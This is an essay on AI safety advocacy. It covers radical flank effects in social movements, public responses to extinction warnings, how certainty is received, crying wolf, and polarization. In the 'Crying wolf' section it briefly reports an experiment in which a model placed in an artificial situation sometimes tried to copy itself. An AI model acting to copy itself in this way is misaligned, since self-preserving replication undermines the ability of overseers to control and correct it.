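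People can contrast moderates with radicals only if they see them as separate groups. Someone who has heard only that "climate activists" blocked a road has nobody to compare them with. Moderates can encourage the comparison by publicly disowning the radicals, and the movement's opponents can undermine it by insisting that the two groups are the same.

The effect may also depend on what makes a group radical. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, distinguish between a group's methods, the amount of change it wants, and its rhetoric, which includes its willingness to compromise. Herbert Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, writes that outside audiences decide how radical a group is by how legitimate they find its aims, words and tactics. A minister and a voter can therefore disagree about whether the same group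 is radical.

### Donations to civil rights organizations

Haines, who coined the term, tested the idea on the American civil rights movement by comparing how much money seven organizations received from outside donors between 1952 and 1970. The National Urban League was the most moderate of the seven and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) the most radical. The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957 onward as the movement became more militant, while SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality lost income after 1965. If radicals had harmed moderates, donations to the moderates should have fallen. Haines concluded that the rise of radical alternatives had moved white Americans to support the moderates. He also noted that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and that both laws met longstanding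 demands of moderate organizations.

In *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990), a review of his book, the political scientist Mary Nell Morgan noted that 46 percent of his income figures were estimated or missing. The seven organizations did not include the Black Panthers or the Black Muslims, whose growing appeal was an important part of his explanation. The Black Power movement and the largest urban riots also can't have started the rise in the moderates' income, which began years earlier. Donors may simply have responded to a cause that was in the news every week.

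Chenoweth and Schock objected that money is only a means to political change. They cited Omar Wasow's research on thousands of American counties in the 1960s and 1970s. People who lived near violent protests were more likely to vote Republican, while frequent nonviolent protest was associated with more votes for Democrats. Riots could therefore have brought moderate organizations donations but also led to their defeat in elections.

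### Experiments on tactics and demands

Historical records can't easily show whether radicals caused the moderates' success or turned radical because the moderates were succeeding without them. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem by running two online experiments on American adults, with 1,116 participants in the first and 1,656 in the second.

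Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and agenda independently. In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to the use of animals for food. Its activists either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, doused delivery trucks in blood and sometimes advocated violence. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its activists either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. In each experiment, all participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

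| What the first group was like | Support for the moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate agenda | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical tactics, moderate agenda | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Moderate tactics, radical agenda | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, radical agenda | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Averaged over both agendas, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.24 points in the animal rights experiment and by 3.8 points in the climate experiment. Both gains are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. A radical agenda had no statistically significant effect on support in either experiment, though it made people identify slightly more with the moderate animal rights group. The researchers suspect that the public takes actions more seriously than mission statements, which groups can write to make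 themselves look good.

The contrast seems to increase support by making people identify more with the moderates. After reading about radical tactics, participants judged the moderate group less extreme and felt closer to it, and those who felt closer to it supported it more. Republicans and Democrats responded in much the same way. But the experiments were well suited to finding contrast, because participants read about one group immediately after the other. The researchers warned that a longer gap might have led people to lump the groups together. Participants also didn't hear from the moderates' opponents, who might have portrayed the two groups as one.

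In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderates gained. This agrees with earlier work by two of the same researchers. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion campaigns, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology site Psyciencia. In all six, extreme actions such as blocking highways and vandalizing property reduced support for the movement that used them. In five, people who reacted badly to the protest also became less supportive of its central cause.

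The dilemma in the title is that extreme protests may also bring attention and put pressure on institutions. James Ozden, a researcher who studies protest, thinks such experiments miss much of this benefit. In a critique summarized in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, he points out that the researchers had every participant read about a protest, whether moderate or extreme. Outside a laboratory, a blockade usually gets far more coverage than a march. Even if each viewer likes the blockade less, it might still do more for the cause in total if the attention itself wins people over. But a larger audience doesn't help if the average viewer comes away less sympathetic than before.

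### Just Stop Oil and newer studies

Ozden helped test the effect outside the laboratory. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. Over about two weeks, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify with and support Friends of the Earth more.

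This is the positive study closest to real politics, because the protest was real and the public learned about it from the news. But the researchers couldn't control who heard about Just Stop Oil, and people who followed climate news more closely that month probably heard more about both groups. Two of the four researchers, Markus Ostarek and Cathy Rogers, later co-wrote Social Change Lab's report in favor of mobilizing people on AI. They are therefore not neutral about protest, though that isn't evidence of an error in the study.

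Other researchers have since had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) gave participants invented newspaper articles about environmental protests. Among 485 people in Britain, support for a nonviolent group rose when a violent group appeared beside it. Among 455 Americans, the main result was a drop in support for the violent group when it appeared beside a nonviolent one. People who already sympathized with the cause reacted more strongly to the groups' tactics.

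The largest experiment, reported in the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, involved 8,001 people in France and found no evidence that extreme protests helped a more moderate climate group. Participants in the protest conditions read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Extreme protests reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These losses were larger for more extreme protests.

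The French and American results may differ because the effect depends on the country, or on exactly how people learn about the moderate group. A small sample probably doesn't explain the difference. If the French researchers divided participants evenly among the four protests and a control condition, each group had about 1,600 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.14 standard deviations almost every time.

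It is also uncertain whether disruptive protest damages the cause. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), Nylund and his colleagues tested 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. Blockades and spray paint could alienate people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence of lower support for the wider movement or for climate action. In *Worth the Risk?* (2025), Joly, Wagner and Carstens likewise found that people disliked obstruction but did not become significantly less supportive of the activists' goals. Most of these studies agree that disruptive activists make themselves unpopular, but they disagree about the effect on the rest of the movement.

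Political leanings and timing may explain some of the disagreement. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* analyzed German news articles and readers' comments about two climate groups, the disruptive Last Generation and the more moderate Fridays for Future. After recent coverage of Last Generation, both left- and right-leaning outlets became relatively more favorable to Fridays for Future, as did commenters on the left, while commenters on the right became less favorable. These changes were short-lived, and the only sign of a lasting effect was a negative one among left-leaning commenters. A survey two weeks after a blockade could therefore record a real gain that soon disappears.

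### Movements with an armed wing

Chenoweth and Schock compared the outcomes of 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. Of the 48 campaigns that took place alongside an armed group, 22 succeeded (46 percent), compared with 35 of the 58 that did not (60 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, so they concluded that armed groups did not reliably help or hurt a campaign's chances of success.

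They did find a possible indirect harm. Campaigns with an armed group alongside them drew about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for the others, after adjusting for the country's population. Larger campaigns succeed more often, so armed groups might lower a campaign's chances by frightening ordinary people away. The causation could also run the other way, if activists take up arms because few people have joined them. The researchers called their statistical results only suggestive because they had so few cases.

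Later evidence is somewhat less favorable to armed groups. In her review *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2023) concluded that organized armed violence appears to reduce a nonviolent movement's chances of success, while the effects of unarmed violence, such as rioting, are less clear. *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (2015), also a statistical study, found that radical flanks were associated with more frequent and more severe state repression.

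No AI protest group resembles an armed insurgency, and a campaign for an AI treaty is not trying to overthrow anyone, so the findings of this research may not apply directly. People in AI safety can probably learn more from the outcome it measures, which is whether the campaign as a whole wins. A moderate group can gain donations and approval without the campaign getting any closer to winning.

### How much of this carries over to AI

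The experiments described above concerned animals, the climate and other causes, not AI. After the first AI protests in 2023, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI*, noted that nobody had done significant research on whether such protests work, and looked for lessons in Europe's protests against genetically modified crops. Applying the radical flank effect to the dispute over AI therefore means reasoning by analogy, and the analogy fits some of the groups much better than others.

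It fits Stop AI fairly well, because of its blockades. It fits MIRI and PauseAI badly. Their demand is radical but their tactics are not, which puts them in the third row of the table, and a radical agenda alone did not significantly raise support for the moderates. This weakens the idea that Yudkowsky's 2023 essay helped the one-sentence extinction statement by contrast. The essay was radical in its demand and its confidence, but its author was writing for a magazine, which is hardly a radical tactic. (He did propose that governments use force, and readers may have reacted to that as they would to a violent protest.)

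The public may not see a ban on superintelligence as radical. Most people in the Future of Life Institute's polling agreed with its call for a prohibition, whereas participants in the animal rights experiment strongly disliked the demand to stop using animals for food. They gave the group that made this demand an average support rating of 2.53, compared with 4.46 for the group with the moderate demand. If most voters already find a ban reasonable, asking for one won't make a request for safety tests look more reasonable to them. It could still have that effect on officials, who have more reason to find a ban extreme.

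The experiments test tactics and demands, so they don't cover claims that extinction is nearly certain. Those claims are closest to what Chenoweth and Schock call rhetoric, on which there is little evidence. Chenoweth and Schock cite Deana Rohlinger's study of the American anti-abortion movement, which found that moderate organizations could benefit from the extreme rhetoric of more rigid ones, but had to distance themselves once those groups turned violent. Dasch and colleagues mention research that credits a radical campaign against fossil fuels with changing how the media framed the climate debate. Both findings give some hope to people who want to widen the Overton window with strong language.

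Extinction warnings differ from slogans about abortion or oil because listeners can judge them as forecasts. Someone who hears that AI will almost surely kill everyone might find a 10 percent estimate sensible by comparison. Or they might decide that people who worry about AI are bad at estimating risks, and discount the 10 percent too. An experiment could test this by varying only how confident one speaker is that AI will kill everyone, then asking participants how much they trust a second speaker who gives a lower estimate.

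The contrast also depends on people recognizing the moderate group. Friends of the Earth had campaigned in Britain for about fifty years before Just Stop Oil appeared, and participants in the experiments read a separate description of each group. As Leicht argued, few people outside AI safety can tell its factions apart. Rogers told Transformer that one of the key lessons of the climate movement is "strategic and tactical diversity", with some groups trying to change how the public thinks and others pressing for specific measures. That division of labor can work without any contrast between the groups. But if AI safety groups also want the radicals to make the moderates look good, someone has to teach the public to tell them apart.

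Moderates could do this by criticizing the radicals in public. According to a study cited by Chenoweth and Schock, conflict inside the Texas women's movement allowed moderates to distance themselves from radicals and appeal to political elites, which helped them achieve their goals. This is probably the most encouraging precedent for AI moderates, because the people they most need to persuade are also officials. Distancing would be harder for organizations that share donors, staff and conferences with the radicals. Public criticism could also drive supporters away from the radicals, and some moderates want the radicals to succeed.

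AI safety moderates are also unusual because many of them advise AI companies or work for them, whereas Friends of the Earth does not earn its income by helping oil companies drill more safely. In the experiments, the contrast with a radical group helped the moderate group because people identified more with the moderates. Someone who distrusts AI companies may instead identify with the protesters outside and see the safety researchers inside as part of what the protesters oppose. Company staff, however, might find the researchers more reasonable after protesters chain themselves to the door. A protest could therefore improve the moderates' standing inside the companies while reducing it among the public.

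Officials may react differently from the public. The opinion studies above measured support among ordinary people, but a moderate AI group usually needs meetings and votes more than popularity. According to *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, several countries have introduced stricter protest laws in response to climate activism. A minister drafting such a law may be unwilling to distinguish between people who blocked a road and people who sent a briefing paper about the same problem.

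A radical group's protest could raise public support for moderates and still hurt them. Suppose a moderate group wants a committee of 20 legislators to approve a bill on safety testing. The bill needs 11 votes, and 12 members plan to vote for it. Then a more radical group blockades an AI company. Voters compare the two groups on the news, and public support for the moderates rises from 40 to 44 percent. But three of the bill's supporters on the committee decide that everyone in AI safety is a nuisance, and withdraw their support. If the committee votes that month, the bill gets 9 votes and fails, even though opinion polls would suggest that the blockade helped the moderates.

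Now suppose the vote is a year away, and every 2 points of public support that last until then win over one committee member. The bill gets two more votes and passes with exactly 11 if the whole gain lasts, but gets only one more and fails with 10 if half of it fades. The German study suggests that at least some of the gain would fade. But officials can also calm down, and if one of the three who withdrew comes back, the bill passes even if half the gain fades. To predict the result, the moderates would need to know how long officials stay angry, which surveys of the public don't measure.

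## How audiences respond to extinction warnings and to certainty

Researchers have begun to test how ordinary people react to extinction warnings. They show participants a warning about AI, then compare their answers with those they gave earlier or with those of people who saw no warning. On average the warnings make people somewhat more worried, but it is much less clear whether this leads them to do anything. Nobody has yet run a controlled study of how officials react.

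### Reading or hearing the warning

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it, and found little or no effect. They also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles, including a warning that AI capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards, participants had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more afraid of losing control of AI.

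The researchers compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and asked different questions about testing and control before and after. The drop in confidence in testing should still interest both sides. Moderates often ask governments to require safety tests, and a reader who has just decided that tests don't work may see little point in requiring them.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk about the book. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after. They estimated, among other things, the chance that AI would cause extinction or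 similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band, but this makes the talk look more persuasive than it was. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Those who knew least about the subject moved most. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.)

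| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The audience had chosen to hear a talk with an alarming title, and 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters asked about the same statement in a 2023 poll. There was no comparison group, and one of the researchers was the speaker, so people may have felt some pressure to agree with him. The second survey came straight after the event, so it can't show whether the new estimates lasted. But the results do suggest that newcomers who are willing to listen for an hour aren't usually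 put off by the argument.

Some campaigners expect audiences to recoil from extinction warnings. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gets attention but then makes people defensive. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death cling to their existing worldview and push the reminder away. They add that people underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they inferred all this from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that it applies to AI.

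Research on fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by frightening them, suggests the opposite. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis of 248 samples totaling 27,372 people. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, and the researchers identified no circumstances in which they backfired. The messages worked better when they told people they could do something effective about the danger, and when they recommended a one-time action rather than a repeated one. Many of the messages concerned health, where a frightened person can get a vaccination or a test, but someone frightened by superintelligence has no equivalent action to take.

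The feeling that a danger is remote may be easier to change. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories with an AI system about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. In one experiment (1,007 participants), the failure was a 14-month wait for a specialist after cuts to science funding; in the other (894 participants), it was a cyberattack on satellites. The writers felt closer to the risk than people who read an expert's story on the same subject, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second.

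Support for the relevant policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations in the satellite experiment but only 0.16 in the science funding experiment. Neither experiment concerned extinction, which is harder to imagine as part of one's own life than a delayed appointment. Still, the results show that a campaign can make a risk feel close but barely change what people want done about it.

### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

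Critics often complain that extinction warnings distract from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 essay on public risk assessment, cites an editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

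The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. In the second, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce the drop. Participants considered present harms more likely than extinction whichever headlines they read.

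This is good evidence that reading about one risk a single time doesn't make people worry less about another. But many critics are more concerned about how institutions respond. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether extinction warnings affect agendas, funding or regulators' attention. For example, a ministry with ten staff working on AI could move five of them from discrimination to loss of control even if every voter still worried about both.

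*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the institutional version of the complaint into steps and questions each one. One step is the claim that extinction talk increases hype and investment in AI. The essay offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting rush made people worry more about extinction. Even if extinction talk had raised investment, critics would still have to show that it took attention away from present harms.

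### What Seismic measured

The evidence campaigners cite most often against leading with extinction comes from the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to make AI a public priority. Its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. Transformer reported that extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

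Despite that ranking, many people worry about losing control of AI. Trippenbach, who works at Seismic, and colleagues cite several polls, including Seismic's, that put the share at around 60 percent. In Seismic's survey, 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. The bigger problem for campaigners was that people ranked AI as a whole below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

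Transformer's description also resembles the result of a separate test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran in October 2025, and the magazine may have meant that test. They showed 1,063 Americans three messages on each of six themes. Every respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children also did well, while those about extinction had the lowest average score.

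Extinction ranked worst or second worst among most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the abstract it performed worst "across all demographics". The method measures only relative appeal, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had moved people.

Three messages are also a small sample for a theme. One about an AI therapist who made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, which was about average without it. A differently worded extinction message might have scored better, though the researchers found that a message's theme usually mattered more than how they presented it.

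This is evidence for opening a petition with jobs or children. It doesn't show that hearing about extinction makes people hostile to the cause, and the experiments above suggest that it generally doesn't.

### From opinion to action

None of these results shows that anyone acted. In the message test, people said what would move them to sign a petition, which is easier than signing one. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom saw this as a political matter, and they often felt it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore do best in the message test and still lead people to retrain rather than take political action.

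Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development, but their paper's main findings concern beliefs about AI. Kestin and Soares did not ask the Harvard audience to do anything. Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches, which show what people do outside a survey. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the one-sentence statement came out in May 2023, but stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. This suggests that news of one person's death can prompt more people to search for regulation than years of extinction warnings, although searching doesn't commit anyone to a campaign.

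The best behavioral evidence so far comes from the lawmakers in ControlAI's campaign who signed a statement mentioning extinction. Each of them had met with an adviser and received a specific request. John Sherman, who came to the subject through Yudkowsky's *TIME* essay, told Transformer that the task is to persuade people "that they can make a difference" more than to persuade them that superintelligence is bad. Research on fear appeals supports him. An extinction warning should work better if it ends with something the listener can do this week.

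### Certainty and stated probabilities

None of the experiments above compared a speaker who called extinction nearly certain with one who gave a lower probability. Psychologists who have studied certainty in other settings distinguish a speaker's confidence from the certainty of what the speaker predicts.

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, 2018) reported 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast an uncertain event. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they did not mind advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice allowed for uncertainty.

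Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found something similar for news and statistics in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In five experiments, admitting uncertainty about figures such as unemployment reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of numbers.

If these findings apply to AI, someone who says "I put it at 20 percent" without apology would do better than someone who says hesitantly that the risk may deserve some attention. A speaker would also gain little by rounding 20 percent up to certainty. Soares and Shlegeris had already come close to agreeing on this. But neither set of experiments was about AI. An unemployment figure comes from an official body with a known method, whereas some well-known researchers put the risk from AI at 5 percent and others at 95 percent, so listeners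 may reasonably wonder whether a precise number means anything.

Stating the probability of extinction calmly can also make people doubt that the speaker is sincere. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes reading Evan Hubinger's announcement that he puts the chance of extinction above 10 percent, and thinking that Hubinger sounded as if he were sharing "a fun little factoid". Wennerberg argued that a person who really expected this would be out of their mind with fear. People might call the members of Stop AI mad, but nobody would accuse them of pretending. This is one outsider's reaction, though it closely matches Soares's complaint about embarrassed speakers. It also suggests that listeners judge sincerity partly by conduct, and a more frightened tone would not change the fact that Hubinger works for an AI company.

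One LessWrong commenter described two ways a warning can fail. Bold speakers can attract ridicule and enemies and lose the argument, or everyone can politely agree while no politician wants to go first, so the argument never happens. The commenter thought boldness made the first failure more likely and the second less likely, and that the second was currently the greater danger. For someone addressing AI researchers, the first is the greater danger. At Harvard, none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate after hearing Soares, although ten people are too few to prove much.

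### A 10 percent chance as a headline

In early 2020 many journalists told readers that the new coronavirus would probably not become a disaster. Scott Alexander later argued that even if the chance of a devastating pandemic had been only 10 percent, that should have been the headline. The journalists' forecast was defensible, but it was bad advice because readers took it to mean they didn't need to do anything.

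Yudkowsky made a related point in 2001 with the example of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many vehicles will cross as expected, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them heavy trucks. He argued that people who pride themselves on not making extreme predictions about AI are being cautious like the accountant when they should be cautious like the engineer.

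In a 2022 survey, 48 percent of researchers who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI's long-term effect would be extremely bad. Few of them act as if they believe the risk is that high. One explanation is that they take a 10 percent risk to mean that things will probably be fine. Another is that the number didn't reflect a real belief. One critic thought many researchers distrust abstract reasoning about extinction altogether and will write a figure on a form without acting on it. If so, a headline quoting their figure would exaggerate how worried they are.

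Large stakes can also make listeners suspicious. In the philosophical thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However unlikely you think he is to pay, he can name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Most people would keep the wallet, because anyone could use the same argument to ask for anything. A listener who hears "it may be unlikely, but everyone would die" can reasonably suspect the same trick, especially if the speaker has something to gain. Wennerberg cites the technology critic Paris Marx, who regards the apocalypse as a story that makes AI companies' products sound more powerful.

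The suspicion is justified when the probability is tiny and the argument relies entirely on the size of the stakes. It is less justified at 10 percent, which is far above the risks people insure against or refuse to accept from an airline. At that level, the speaker can leave out future generations and talk only about the listener's own chance of dying. But this helps only if the listener believes the estimate, and a listener who suspects a trick will doubt the estimate first. For that listener, the reasons behind the estimate matter more than the number of lives at stake.

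Some advocates have found that many people will accept a 10 percent risk of extinction in exchange for superintelligence. One told the Effective Altruism Forum that he therefore gives his real estimate, about 90 percent, which very few will accept. An advocate whose own estimate is 10 percent can't honestly use his number and has to argue that a 10 percent risk is too high.

### Crying wolf

At the DealBook Summit in late 2024, Kevin Roose said AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems and the world had not ended. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who was worried about AI took the charge seriously and asked on Twitter for any specific forecast of an AI catastrophe that had proved false, but received none that qualified. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast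 wrong before 2043. When OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 in 2019, it was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not extinction.

The call reached fewer than 10,000 people, many of them sympathetic, so it could easily have missed some examples. The writer did find proposals that looked worse in hindsight. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, recommended strict controls on models trained with as few as 10²³ operations, a level that public models had already passed. Asking for a precaution differs from predicting a disaster without it, but the writer conceded that opponents would treat the two alike. The writer also thought that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appeared within ten years, it would be fair to say the field had cried wolf, and advised advocates to emphasize their uncertainty.

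One reader replied that urgent political action is very hard to get if every statement about the issue is hedged, and that overconfidence would hurt credibility only with technical people, who mattered less than voters and officials. Another complained that a popular Twitter account had exaggerated an experiment by Anthropic and other researchers. The researchers had put a model in an artificial situation in which it sometimes tried to copy itself, and the account presented this as a clear sign that "everyone you love might be dead soon". Others argued over whether leaving out the setup was ordinary summarizing or dishonest. This kind of false alarm may do more damage than a distant forecast, because skeptics can check it right away.

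Research outside AI suggests that false alarms reduce trust, and that confident speakers lose more of it. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had people judge witnesses. People initially found confident witnesses more believable. But when witnesses turned out to be wrong about something, those who had been sure of it lost more credibility than those who had not, and could end up less believable than the less confident witnesses.

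People may also stop acting on warnings if many prove false. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms, other things being equal. People who hear dozens of tornado warnings can learn how often they come true, but nobody can learn this about extinction warnings from experience.

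A warning can also look false because people heeded it. Programmers spent years fixing the date problem in old software before January 2000, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that the fears had been silly. If governments halted the development of superintelligence and no catastrophe followed, people could say the same about the extinction warnings.

Some recent warnings have dates. In November 2026 Shlegeris wrote that there was a "maybe 20%" chance that AI misalignment would stop people going about their normal lives within a year, because they were dead, enslaved or affected by collateral damage such as war. By his estimate, there is roughly an 80 percent chance that his warning will look like a false alarm by November 2027.

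An uneventful year should not hurt his credibility much if listeners remember the number. If a listener starts out thinking the true chance is equally likely to be his 20 percent or 1 percent, that year should lower the listener's confidence in the 20 percent figure from 50 percent to about 45. If another speaker had said 95 percent for the same year, the listener's confidence in that figure should fall from 50 percent to about 5.

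Yudkowsky is nearly certain of extinction only if someone builds superintelligence, and he has set no date, so an uneventful year is not evidence against his claim. But anyone who heard the claim from Peter Doocy, who left out the condition, would have reason to think that each quiet year since 2023 had proved Yudkowsky wrong.

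## Polarization and the charge of being a cult

Some people hold failed forecasts against those who warn about extinction. Others dismiss the warnings without considering them, because they have already decided what kind of person gives them. AI safety advocates fear that AI risk will become a party issue, and also that people of every party will regard them as a sect or a paid campaign. Either can happen without the other. Gun control, for example, is intensely partisan in the United States, but few people call its supporters a cult.

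Confident warnings of extinction could help divide the parties. People who think extinction is nearly certain will usually demand a ban, which would threaten companies whose owners may donate heavily to one party. Politicians in that party would then have a reason to reject both the warning and the ban. But campaign money, data centers or a president's hostile remark could divide the parties even if every advocate spoke cautiously.

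Certainty about how the world will end invites comparison to a sect more directly, because such claims are best known from prophets. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian account of a *New York Times* essay from September 2026, groups warnings about AI with those about climate change and Covid. The essayist complains that people who extrapolate a rising trend and present the result as humanity's possible fate sound like prophets, even when they want to prevent it. The essay also mentions panics popular on the right, such as those over the border and the "woke mind virus".

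Confident predictions of extinction can discredit more cautious estimates. In September 2026 the writer Andrew Doyle warned that people would be tempted to dismiss AI researchers as doom-mongers like Guy McPherson, an ecology professor who had predicted that no humans would be left by 2026. Doyle's concern extended to researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, who put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. This gives advocates of measured messaging a reason to resent confident forecasters, but it also shows that Hinton's caution might not protect him from being dismissed.

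Some groups look like sects for reasons unrelated to certainty. At its March 2026 protest, Stop the AI Race asked only for a conditional pause. But Transformer found a mostly male, nearly all-white crowd carrying signs that few passers-by could have understood. One demanded a pause "if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID", an allusion to the OpenAI board's explanation for firing Sam Altman in 2023. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade Research, told online creators that words like "mesa-optimizers" mean nothing to outsiders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He gets further with strangers in bars and airports by saying "I think we might all die", which is blunt without claiming certainty and makes them ask for more.

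### From sales pitch to paid panic

Many critics suspect that extinction warnings serve the companies that build AI. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused companies that train large models of pushing for regulation that would burden their competitors, including those that release their models openly. He also wrote that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors.

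The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, had attacked the argument itself a month earlier. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that critics accused them of destroying the world but offered no standard argument or single text they could answer. Yudkowsky and Soares had published their book two months before, but it represents the views of only part of the field. Lowering the estimated probability of extinction would not make the warning easier to falsify, which is the complaint in the title. If someone built superintelligence with present methods and everyone survived, that would refute the claim that extinction is nearly certain, but a 10 percent estimate would still look reasonable.

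By April 2026, David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had blamed consumers' dislike of AI on what he called "the Doomer Industrial Complex", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The newspaper reported that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and tech figures allied with Trump also called safety advocates "doomers" and accused them of promoting regulation that would favor Anthropic. Sacks's phrase, a play on "military-industrial complex", was aimed at the advocates' organizations, but it would apply equally to a think tank that asked only for transparency reports. Donors pay for some of the public warnings, as he implied, but he had recently launched his own AI super PAC.

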